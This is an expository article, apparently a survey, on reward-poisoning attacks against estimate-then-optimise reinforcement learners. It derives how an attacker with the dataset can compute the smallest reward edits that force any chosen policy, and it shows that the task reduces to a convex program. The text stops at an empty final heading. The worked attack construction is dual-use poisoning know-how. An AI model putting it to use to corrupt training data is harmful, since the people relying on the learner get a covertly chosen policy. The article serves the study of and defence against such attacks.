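# Data poisoning of certainty-equivalence learners, and when the attack is a convex optimisation problem

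## How an estimate-then-optimise learner turns data into a policy

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters the records a machine-learning system will learn from, so that the system learns what the attacker wants. Early research on such attacks dealt with systems that predict labels, and later research with bandit problems, in which a system chooses repeatedly among a few options. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act over many steps. They attacked certainty-equivalence learners, also called estimate-then-optimise learners, which fit a model of their environment to recorded data and then act as if the model were exact. For these learners, finding a small alteration that works can be a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve with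 a guarantee that no better solution exists.

### Markov decision processes

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general setting. An agent picks an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses the observation to update its internal state before it picks again. In the simplest version the observation reveals everything relevant about the environment. That version is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

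- a set of states $\mathcal S$, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions $\mathcal A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1.

The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. How the agent came to be in that state makes no difference.

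The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward that arrives $\tau$ steps from now a weight of $\gamma^\tau$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.35. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, whereas the undiscounted sum would be infinite. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents discounting as a mathematical convenience that makes the algorithms and their analysis much simpler.

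A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare actions under a policy, researchers use the Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau}R(s_\tau,a_\tau)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right].$$

This is the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The action $a$ need not be the one that $\pi$ prescribes in $s$.

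An optimal policy earns at least as much as any other policy from every starting state. Its Q-values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'\in\mathcal S}P(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A}Q^*(s',a')\Bigr].$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Once the agent has $Q^*$, it acts optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

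The unknown $Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration is one way to solve for it. It starts with any table of numbers, substitutes it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new table, and repeats. If the entries of two starting tables differ by at most $d$, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one round, because the immediate rewards are the same in both and the next-state values are multiplied by $\gamma$. With repeated rounds, every starting table therefore converges to the same limit. This means the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so the rewards and transition probabilities determine the optimal Q-values. The optimal policy may still not be unique, since two actions can tie for the highest value.

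### From records to an estimated process

A batch learner learns once, without exploring, from a batch dataset, which is a fixed set of $T$ records $(s_t,a_t,r_t,s'_t)$. Each record gives a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the next state. The tabular certainty-equivalence learner handles problems with few enough states and actions to list.

Its first step is estimation. Write $n(s,a)$ for the number of records in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ for the number of those that led to state $s'$. The learner counts next states and averages rewards:

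$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)},\qquad \hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{n(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a}r_t.$$

The sum includes only the records of the given state-action pair. Suppose a dataset holds four records of one state-action pair, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 2, and three of them led to state $x$ and one to state $y$. The learner estimates the reward as 1 and the transition probabilities as 0.75 for $x$ and 0.25 for $y$.

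The first formula is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of probabilities under which the recorded transitions were most likely. The second is the least-squares estimate, because the mean of a set of rewards is the number with the smallest total squared distance from them. Both formulas need at least one record for every state-action pair, because otherwise they divide by zero. The number of records for each pair is the dataset's coverage. The recorded rewards affect only $\hat R$, so editing them does not change $\hat P$.

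In the second step the learner puts $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ into the Bellman equation, solves it, and adopts the resulting policy. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) explain in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* that the agent computes the behaviour it would choose if it were certain that the estimated process was the real one. The method is also called the plug-in approach, and *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) describes it as arguably the simplest algorithm for the problem the paper addresses.

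With honest data the method performs very well. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner already knows them, so that it has to estimate only the transitions. Suppose also that the dataset holds $N$ records spread evenly over all state-action pairs. By a bound in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the learned policy then falls short of the optimal one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

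$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\log(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. A finer analysis improves the dependence on $\gamma$, but no method can improve the dependence on the number of states, actions and records. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent random draws, so the guarantee covers bad luck in sampling but not a file that someone has edited.

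### A two-state example

Ma and colleagues illustrate their attack on an MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions, *stay* and *move*. *Stay* keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1. *Move* takes it to the other state and gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the dataset has one record for each state-action pair.

| State | Action | Recorded reward | Next state | Optimal Q-value |
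|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 10 |
| A | move | 0 | B | 9 |
| B | stay | 1 | B | 10 |
| B | move | 0 | A | 9 |

Estimation is trivial here because each average covers a single reward and each transition has an estimated probability of 1. The real process is also deterministic, so the learner's model is exactly right.

To find the Q-values, suppose that staying is optimal in both states. Then $Q(\text{A, stay}) = 1 + 0.9\,Q(\text{A, stay})$, which gives 10. An agent that moves from A collects nothing, then stays in B forever, so $Q(\text{A, move}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The same calculation applies to B. Since 10 exceeds 9, staying is the better action in both states, as supposed, and these values satisfy the Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so they are the optimal values. Value iteration approaches them gradually. Starting from zero, ten rounds bring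 the value of staying to about 6.51 and that of moving to about 5.51, and the gap between the two is 1 from the first round onwards.

The figure of 9 is the value of moving once and then behaving optimally. An agent that always moves collects no reward, so under that policy the Q-value of moving is 0 and the Q-value of staying once is 1. To make the learner adopt this poor policy, an attacker has to reverse the ranking of the two actions in both states.

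### The control version

In control engineering, states and actions are usually lists of real numbers, such as a vehicle's position and velocity and the force on it, so a table can't hold them all. Engineers often assume instead that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and that the loss (the reward with its sign reversed) is a quadratic function of the state and action. The optimal controller for such a system, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), sets the action as a linear function of the state. The certainty-equivalence version fits the linear dynamics to recorded data by least squares, then computes the regulator for the fitted system. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (2025) still presents this as a standard way to control a system with unknown parameters.

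Here too there is a strong guarantee for honest data. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) bounded the extra cost of acting on the fitted model and proved that this bound is proportional to the square of the error in the model's parameters. The bound holds only when the error is small. A robust controller, which allows for error in its model, keeps its guarantee at much larger errors.

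Mania and colleagues assume the loss is known, which is common in engineering because the loss expresses what the designer wants. The controller that Ma and colleagues attack also estimates its loss, from the recorded rewards. This restricts the control result, because an attacker who could edit only rewards could not change the policy if the designer had specified the loss in advance.

### Where the name comes from

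The term comes from economics. Lecture notes titled *Certainty equivalence* trace it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) showed that, under certain conditions, a planner who maximises expected utility chooses the same first action as one who sets every uncertain quantity to its mean. According to QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a planner facing a linear-quadratic problem can work out the best rule as if the future were known and then insert forecasts. Larger random shocks lower the total value the planner can expect but leave the decision rule unchanged.

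Simon and Theil's theorem covers random shocks to a system whose workings the planner knows. A certainty-equivalence learner also treats an estimate of those workings as the truth, which the theorem does not justify. This practice has a long history in adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with controlling imperfectly known systems. *Adaptive Control* (2024) names Kalman (1958) as the probable originator of indirect adaptive control, in which the controller's settings come from an estimated model, and credits Åström and Wittenmark (1973) with the term "self-tuning". Doubts about the practice are also old. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) lists the fragility of certainty-equivalent control among the reasons engineers developed robust adaptive methods.

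### The attacker

A threat model sets out an attacker's knowledge, powers and aims. In Ma and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the entire original dataset and knows the learner's algorithm, including how it estimates rewards and transitions. If several transition estimates fit the data equally well, the attacker also knows which one the learner will pick.

In reward poisoning, the attacker may replace the recorded rewards $\mathbf r^0=(r^0_0,\dots,r^0_{T-1})$ with any real numbers $\mathbf r=(r_0,\dots,r_{T-1})$ before learning starts, but does not change the states, actions or next states. The attacker aims to make the learner adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ with the smallest possible change to the rewards.

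In a test-time attack, the attacker tampers with what the agent perceives, for instance by changing pixels in the image of a Pong game, so that the agent takes a wrong action while its policy stays the same. Reward poisoning changes the policy itself, and the attacker does not need to be present when the agent acts.

These assumptions favour the attacker, who knows everything that could help and faces no check on whether an edited reward looks plausible. The reward changes calculated under them are those the best-informed attacker of this type would need. An attacker who knew less, or who had to get past a filter on out-of-range rewards, would have to change the rewards at least as much, and often more.

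### The cheapest attack as an optimisation problem

The attack cost is a norm, a measure of the overall size of the change:

$$\|\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\|_\alpha=\Bigl(|r_0-r^0_0|^\alpha+\dots+|r_{T-1}-r^0_{T-1}|^\alpha\Bigr)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \alpha\ge 1.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). With $\alpha=2$, it is the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ2), and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single change (ℓ∞). If an attacker alters four rewards by 3, 4, 0 and 0, the cost is 7 in the ℓ1 norm, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞. A hundred edits of 0.1 each give costs of 10, 1 and 0.1 in the same three norms, so a reported attack cost is hard to interpret without the norm and the size of the dataset.

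Ma and colleagues write the attacker's task as follows:

$$\min_{\mathbf r,\,\hat R}\;\|\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\|_\alpha$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\arg\min_{R}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(r_t-R(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2,\qquad \{\pi^\dagger\}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;V_{\hat P,\hat R}(\pi).$$

Here $V_{\hat P,\hat R}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total reward from following $\pi$ in the estimated process. The task is a bilevel problem, meaning that its constraints include another optimisation problem. The attacker minimises the size of the edit, and the constraints contain the learner's two steps, fitting the rewards and then finding the best policy. The braces around $\pi^\dagger$ mean that the target must be the only optimal policy, because the learner might choose a different one in a tie.

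Bilevel problems are generally difficult, and the two-state example shows one reason. If the attacker raises the recorded reward for moving out of A from 0 to 0.5, the Q-value of that action rises from 9 to 9.5. Staying is still better, so the policy does not change. The learner's choice in A switches only when the edited reward passes 1. Until then, a search that makes small edits and checks the policy finds no sign that it is heading the right way.

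The example also exposes a technical difficulty. An edited reward of exactly 1 produces a tie, while for any reward above 1 there is a slightly smaller one that also works. No cheapest edit exists, just as there is no smallest number greater than 1. The remedy is to demand a margin $\varepsilon>0$, fixed in advance, by which the target action must beat every alternative:

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s).$$

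The boundary now belongs to the permitted set, and the minimum is well defined.

Whether a computer can reliably find that minimum depends on convexity. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. A function on such a set is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set, so every local minimum is also a global one.

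To prove this, suppose no permitted point near $x$ has a lower objective value than $x$, but some distant permitted point $y$ does. Every point on the segment from $x$ to $y$ is permitted because the set is convex, and every one except $x$ has a lower value than $x$ because the function is convex. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to $x$, which contradicts the supposition.

The attack cost is always convex, since every norm with $\alpha\ge1$ is convex. For the attack to be a convex optimisation problem, the set of edits that produce the target policy must also be convex, and this is the harder condition to meet.

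Without this guarantee, a solver can get stuck at a local optimum. It may have found an edit that works, but the edit's cost is only an upper bound on the minimum, and an edit with a far lower cost may exist. The solver may also fail to find a working edit when one exists. In a convex program, the computed minimum is the true minimum, up to numerical rounding, so if it is 50, a defender knows that no edit meeting the same constraints has a cost of 49.

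## Why this kind of learner is exposed to altered data

An attacker can look for the smallest edit only if some edit produces the target policy, and that depends on how the learner uses its data. A certainty-equivalence learner keeps no measure of its uncertainty, averages the rewards, picks the action with the highest Q-value, and follows a fixed procedure that an attacker can repeat. Each of these properties helps the attacker, though some matter less than they seem to, and other kinds of learner share several of them.

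### No allowance for error

When the learner solves the Bellman equation, it treats an average over two records as equally reliable as an average over two thousand. An attacker can exploit this by editing the data for state-action pairs with few records, where changing a single reward has a large effect on the average.

Learners are still open to attack even if they put a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value, around each average and take its width into account when choosing actions. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) shows this for several learners sharing one dataset, and its results also cover a single learner. The attacker has to raise the lower end of the target action's interval above the upper end of every other action's interval, by the required margin.

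For example, suppose a learner makes a single choice between two actions with 100 records each. The target action's average reward is 1 below the other's, and the attacker wants it to lead by a margin of 0.1. Against a certainty-equivalence learner, the attacker must change the difference between the two averages by 1.1. If the learner instead uses intervals that extend 0.2 on either side of each average, the required change is 1.5. The total change to the rewards, measured in the ℓ1 norm, rises from 110 to 150.

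The intervals give so little protection because they are centred on the edited average and their width depends on the number of records, which the attacker doesn't change. Standard widths are proportional to one over the square root of that number. With 10,000 records for each action, the intervals would extend only 0.02 on either side and add less than 4% to the cost.

Intervals for the rewards protect the learner more when data are scarce. Suppose that rewards must lie between $-b$ and $b$, the task lasts $H$ steps, and the intervals have half-width $\rho$. Wu and colleagues proved that an attack with margin $\varepsilon$ exists whenever $\varepsilon\le 2b-(H+1)\rho$. With few records, $\rho$ can be too large for this condition to hold, and the attacker may then have no edit that works.

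### One record can move an average to any value

Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather trace the concept to Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971, and its finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

The mean of $n$ numbers has a breakdown point of $1/n$, which approaches zero as the dataset grows. Changing one of the numbers by $nm$ changes the mean by $m$, for any $m$. An attacker can bring the average of a hundred rewards of 1 down to 0 by replacing one of them with −99.

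Least-squares regression, which the LQR learner uses, also has a breakdown point of $1/n$, according to *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022). With several coefficients to fit, an attacker who edits one reward can move the ordinary least-squares estimate any distance, but only along a fixed line. The tabular learner's transition probabilities are harder to move, because changing the next state in one of $n$ records shifts a probability by at most $1/n$.

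Replacing the mean with the median would hinder an attacker who could edit only a few records, because the median has a breakdown point of about 50%. This protection does not extend to Ma and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker may edit every reward and is penalised for the size of the changes rather than their number.

Suppose a state-action pair has 101 records, all with a reward of 1. To bring the mean down to 0, the attacker needs changes that add up to 101. To bring the median down to 0, the attacker only needs to lower 51 of the rewards by 1 each, a total of 51, so moving the median takes a smaller change in the ℓ1 norm. For a pair with only one record, as in the two-state example, the median and the mean are equal.

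A few extreme edits can succeed because the breakdown point is low, but an attacker who makes many small edits doesn't depend on this. If all rewards had to lie in a range of width $w$, one edit could move an average of $n$ rewards by at most $w/n$, which would limit the effect of extreme edits.

### Where a small shift changes the policy

Q-values change smoothly with the rewards. If no reward changes by more than $d$, no optimal Q-value changes by more than

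$$d+\gamma d+\gamma^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-\gamma},$$

because the agent may meet the change again at every later step. With $\gamma=0.9$ the largest possible effect is $10d$.

The learner picks whichever action has the highest Q-value, so its policy doesn't change smoothly with the rewards. With a finite set of actions, the policy stays the same as long as the best action in each state keeps its lead. Where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can switch the learner from one to the other. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this effect as a source of unstable behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement learning.

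The discount factor affects how close two Q-values must be for a small edit to change the agent's choice. In the two-state example, the Q-value of staying in A is 1 higher than that of moving, so an attacker who edits only the reward for moving must raise it by more than 1 to change the choice in A. Lowering the reward for staying in A from 1 to just under 0.9 also changes that choice. An agent that stays collects the reduced reward at every step, so a cut of 0.1 lowers the value of staying forever by 1.

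By spreading the change over three rewards, the attacker can make each edit smaller still:

| State and action | Original reward | Edited reward | Optimal Q-value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| A, move | 0 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| B, move | 0 | 0 | 8.55 |

The two actions in A now tie, and slightly larger edits make the learner move. If every edit is below 0.05, each Q-value changes by less than 0.5, so a gap of 1 cannot close.

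Xu also proves that the jump disappears if the learner receives a bonus for choosing at random (entropy regularisation). The policy then changes gradually with the rewards, but it is more random. An attacker can still shift the probabilities with larger edits.

The linear quadratic regulator has no such jump, since its actions are real numbers and its formula varies continuously with the estimated model. Ma and colleagues still attacked it successfully, so an attack can succeed without a discontinuity, although discontinuity lets some attacks on tabular learners work with very small changes to the data.

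### Random error and chosen error

The same learner copes well with noise. In the linear control problem that Mania and colleagues studied, the error in the estimated dynamics generally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Their bound on the learner's extra cost is proportional to the square of that error, so it shrinks as $1/N$. The bound for the robust controller they compared it with shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. A hundred times as much data divides the first bound by 100 and the second by 10.

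These rates depend on random errors cancelling out. Suppose the dataset holds 10,000 records of staying in A, and each reward has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average reward will typically be off by about 0.001. If an attacker instead lowers every reward by slightly more than 0.1, the changes don't cancel out, so the average falls by the same amount, which is enough to make the learner leave A. Random noise would have to shift the average by about a hundred standard errors to do the same. Collecting more records makes that even less likely, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who edits the new records too.

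The bound for linear control holds for any small enough error in the estimated dynamics, whether noise or an attacker caused it. But only random error reliably shrinks as the learner gets more records. The bound also assumes the loss is known, so it does not cover altered rewards.

### Rewards alone can install any policy

The properties described so far make attacks easier. Ma and colleagues also proved that an attacker can make the tabular learner adopt any policy, which those properties do not establish. They did so by showing that, with the transition probabilities fixed, reward functions and tables of optimal Q-values correspond one to one.

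In one direction, each reward function gives exactly one table, because the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. For the other direction, take any table $Q$, write $V(s')$ for its highest value in state $s'$, and rearrange the Bellman equation to obtain the rewards:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Every term on the right-hand side is known, so the formula gives exactly one reward for each state-action pair. With these rewards, $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so $Q$ is the table of optimal Q-values. Every table is therefore optimal for exactly one reward function.

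The attacker can therefore write down a table of Q-values in which the target policy is best and calculate the rewards that produce it, instead of adjusting rewards and seeing what policy results. Xu uses the same method to prove that the policy jumps at a tie. Raising the Q-value of one tied action by a small amount $h$ makes that action the only best one, and the rewards that produce the new table differ from the old ones by at most $(1+\gamma)h$.

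For an arbitrary target policy $\pi^\dagger$, Ma and colleagues choose the simplest possible table:

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon & \text{if } a=\pi^\dagger(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The target action leads by exactly $\varepsilon$ in every state. The highest value in every state is also $\varepsilon$, so the sum in the formula equals $\varepsilon$ whatever the transition probabilities are. The required rewards are

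$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\varepsilon & \text{if } a=\pi^\dagger(s),\\ -\gamma\varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker writes these rewards into the records of the corresponding state-action pairs. All records of a pair then hold the same reward, so the learner's average for that pair equals that reward, and the learner adopts $\pi^\dagger$. The attack is therefore feasible whenever every state-action pair has at least one record.

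In the two-state example with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, if the target policy is to always move, the construction sets the reward for moving to 0.1 and for staying to −0.9. Moving forever is then worth $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$, and staying once before moving forever is worth $-0.9+0.9\times1=0$. The ℓ2 norm of the change in rewards is about 2.69.

Adding the same constant to every reward can lower the attack's ℓ2 cost. It raises all Q-values equally and so leaves the policy and the margin unchanged. Adding 0.9 here gives a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying, at an ℓ2 cost of 2. Ma and colleagues obtained the same rewards by solving the optimisation problem. The construction proves that an attack exists, but its ℓ2 cost may be well above the minimum.

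A limit on the range of rewards cannot by itself rule out an attack. The target actions' rewards exceed the others by a margin of only $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can add a suitable constant to fit all the rewards into any interval of width $\varepsilon$. If the permitted interval is narrow, the attacker must use a small margin, but the plain learner adopts the target policy with any positive margin.

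The proof requires that the attacker can set the reward of each state-action pair separately. In linear control, the attacker can make the learner adopt only policies that are optimal for some permitted quadratic loss. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that when rewards depend on fixed features of the state and action, some environments resist every low-cost attack, even if the learner is standard.

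### What the attacker has to know

A certainty-equivalence learner computes its policy deterministically from its data file, except perhaps when breaking ties, and the margin rules ties out. An attacker who knows the procedure can therefore run it on an edited file and see the resulting policy before the learner receives any data.

Keeping the procedure secret would not prevent the attack. In the construction above, the attacker gives all actions the same base reward in every state and adds $\varepsilon$ for the target action. An agent that follows the target policy then earns the highest available reward at every step, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor are, so the attacker does not need to know them.

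Knowing $\gamma$ lets the attacker work out how large the edit must be. Lowering one reward by just over 0.1 was enough to make the agent leave A because $\gamma$ was 0.9. With $\gamma=0.5$, staying in A forever is worth 2 and moving is worth 1, so the attacker would have to lower the reward by more than 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know $\gamma$ must either guess it and risk failure or make a larger edit than necessary.

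### Learners that build no model

Many reinforcement-learning methods never estimate transition probabilities. One of the best known is Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and adjusts it one record at a time:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Bigl(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far each record moves the entry. Over many passes through a fixed dataset, with suitably shrinking steps, each entry converges to a value equal to the average of the expression in large brackets over all records of that pair. In those records, the average of $r$ is $\hat R(s,a)$ and the next states occur in the proportions $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$, so the table converges to the solution of the Bellman equation that the certainty-equivalence learner solves.

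Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) give a theorem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of the decision process built from the batch's counts. A state-action pair with no records keeps its starting value, which an attacker cannot change by editing rewards.

A related result concerns temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a given policy instead of searching for the best one. Sutton proved in 1988 that its basic batch version converges to the certainty-equivalence estimate when rewards arrive only at the end and are not discounted. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to discounted rewards at every step, for data collected by the policy being evaluated.

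A dataset with altered rewards that misleads the tabular certainty-equivalence learner will also mislead tabular Q-learning run to convergence. Both are vulnerable because they treat the recorded rewards as correct, even though Q-learning doesn't build a model.

Because of the margin, the attack also works on learners that only come close to the optimum. Suppose that in the process estimated from the altered data, the target action is worth at least $\varepsilon$ more than any other action in every state. A policy that chooses another action in some state is then worth at least $\varepsilon$ less than the optimum from that state, even if it acts optimally afterwards. Any learner whose policy falls short of the optimum by less than $\varepsilon$ from every state must therefore have learned the target policy, whatever algorithm it used. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching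 in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, likewise attack agents whose algorithm the attacker does not know, including Q-learning agents.

The attacker's predictions are less accurate when the learner uses neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same records of a simulated hopping robot. One agent gathered the records by controlling the robot, while the other only learned from them. The second agent performed much worse in every trial, so knowing the records and the algorithm was not enough to predict the resulting policy.

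Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that Ma and colleagues' attack assumes a learner that finds the best policy overall. Recent methods for fixed datasets avoid actions that the data do not cover well, so an attacker may be unable to make them learn a target policy that relies on such actions. Xu and colleagues' attack assumes only that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy among those the dataset supports. It works against most of the neural-network learners they tested, but it aims only to make the learner perform badly, not to install a particular policy.

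An attacker can target a specific policy for a certainty-equivalence learner, rather than only predict that the learner will perform poorly. The learner's averages and Bellman equation are explicit formulas, so the attacker can write them into the optimisation problem as constraints and search for the smallest edit to the data that produces exactly that policy.

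## Proof for small decision problems: the attack as a convex program

For environments small enough to list in a table, Ma and colleagues replaced both of the learner's steps in the bilevel problem with linear equations and inequalities. The attacker then solves a single minimisation over a convex set.

### From two levels to one

Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero shows that the learner's least-squares estimate of each reward is an average. The attacker can therefore replace the learner's minimisation in the problem with the formula for that average. The formula is linear in the edited rewards because the count $n(s,a)$ depends only on the recorded states and actions, which the attacker does not change.

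The transition estimates $\hat P$ are constants for the same reason, and the attacker can calculate them from the original file. The Bellman equation multiplies transition probabilities by Q-values, so if the attacker could alter the transitions too, the equation would contain products of unknowns and would no longer be linear.

The search for the best policy is harder to remove, because the Bellman optimality equation contains a maximum over actions, and such equations generally describe sets that are not convex. For example, the set of triples $(x,y,z)$ with $z=\max(x,y)$ contains $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ but not their midpoint $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$, because $\max(0.5,\,0.5)=0.5$.

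The attacker can get rid of the maximum by using the target policy. In a successful attack the target action has the highest Q-value in every state, so $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is simply $Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$. With this substitution the whole problem becomes

$$\min_{\mathbf r,\,\hat R,\,Q}\;\|\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\|_\alpha$$

subject to, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{n(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a}r_t,$$

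$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a),$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).$$

The substitution is valid only if the target action is the best one, which the last line guarantees. Suppose some rewards, averages and Q-values satisfy all the constraints. The inequalities make the target action's value the maximum in every state, so the table $Q$ also satisfies the original Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the learner will compute these Q-values and adopt $\pi^\dagger$. Conversely, if an edit makes the learner's Q-value for the target action at least $\varepsilon$ higher than for any other action in every state, the learner's Q-values satisfy every line of the program. The program therefore permits exactly the edits that install the target policy with margin $\varepsilon$.

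Every constraint is a linear equation or inequality, so the permitted set is convex. If two edits work, their record-by-record average also works, because the averaged rewards produce the average of the two Q-tables, and the target action still leads by $\varepsilon$. This depends on both edits having the same optimal policy. When two sets of rewards have different optimal policies, the optimal Q-values for the averaged rewards can be lower than the average of the two Q-tables.

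The reformulation also solves the problem that the policy stays the same under small edits and then changes abruptly. It treats the Q-values as unknowns, and these change whenever the rewards do, so a solver can measure how far an edit is from succeeding.

### The size of the problem

With $T$ records, the program has $T+2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ unknowns, $2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ equations and $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ inequalities. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10,000 records, it has 10,800 unknowns, 800 equations and 300 inequalities. The program compares actions one state at a time, so it does not have to compare the target with each of the $4^{100}$ possible policies.

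The attacker needs to choose only one reward change per state-action pair, however many records the pair has. Ma and colleagues proved that at least one attack with the smallest possible norm shifts all of a pair's rewards by the same amount. If an attack changes them by different amounts, the attacker can replace each change with the average change for that pair. The learner's reward estimate stays the same, and the norm cannot increase. For example, if a pair has two records with changes of 4 and 0, the replacement changes are 2 and 2. The ℓ1 norm is still 4, while the ℓ2 norm falls from 4 to about 2.83 and the ℓ∞ norm from 4 to 2.

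The attacker can therefore solve for one shift $\psi(s,a)$ per pair and minimise

$$\left(\sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\,|\psi(s,a)|^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the larger example, 400 shifts replace 10,000 separate edits. Under the ℓ1 norm, the attacker can also concentrate a pair's entire change in one record without increasing the attack's total size.

### What the margin costs

The margin guarantees that an optimal edit exists. With a fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the permitted set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, which strict inequalities would exclude. The feasibility proof in the previous section shows that the set contains at least one edit. Discarding every edit with a higher objective value than that one leaves a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches its minimum on such a set.

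However, the margin excludes some edits that would have worked. As Ma and colleagues point out, the program's solution can therefore change the rewards more than the attack needs. We can bound the excess by starting from any edit that leaves the target action at least tied for best in every state, then raising all recorded rewards for target actions by $\varepsilon/2$ and lowering all the others by $\varepsilon/2$.

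An agent following the target policy now earns $\varepsilon/2$ more at every step, so the value of every state rises by the same amount. The future part of every Q-value rises equally too, whichever action the agent takes. Only the immediate rewards change the comparison between actions, and they add exactly $\varepsilon$ to the target action's lead. The adjustment changes each of the $T$ records by $\varepsilon/2$, so

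$$\text{infimum}\;\le\;\text{minimum with margin }\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{infimum}+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,T^{1/\alpha},$$

where the infimum is the greatest lower bound on the cost of attacks with any positive margin. The excess is at most $\varepsilon/2$ in the ℓ∞ norm, $\varepsilon\sqrt T/2$ in ℓ2 and $\varepsilon T/2$ in ℓ1. An attacker who wants the cheapest edit can make $\varepsilon$ tiny, though a larger margin is safer against a learner that only approximates the optimal policy.

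### Linear and quadratic versions

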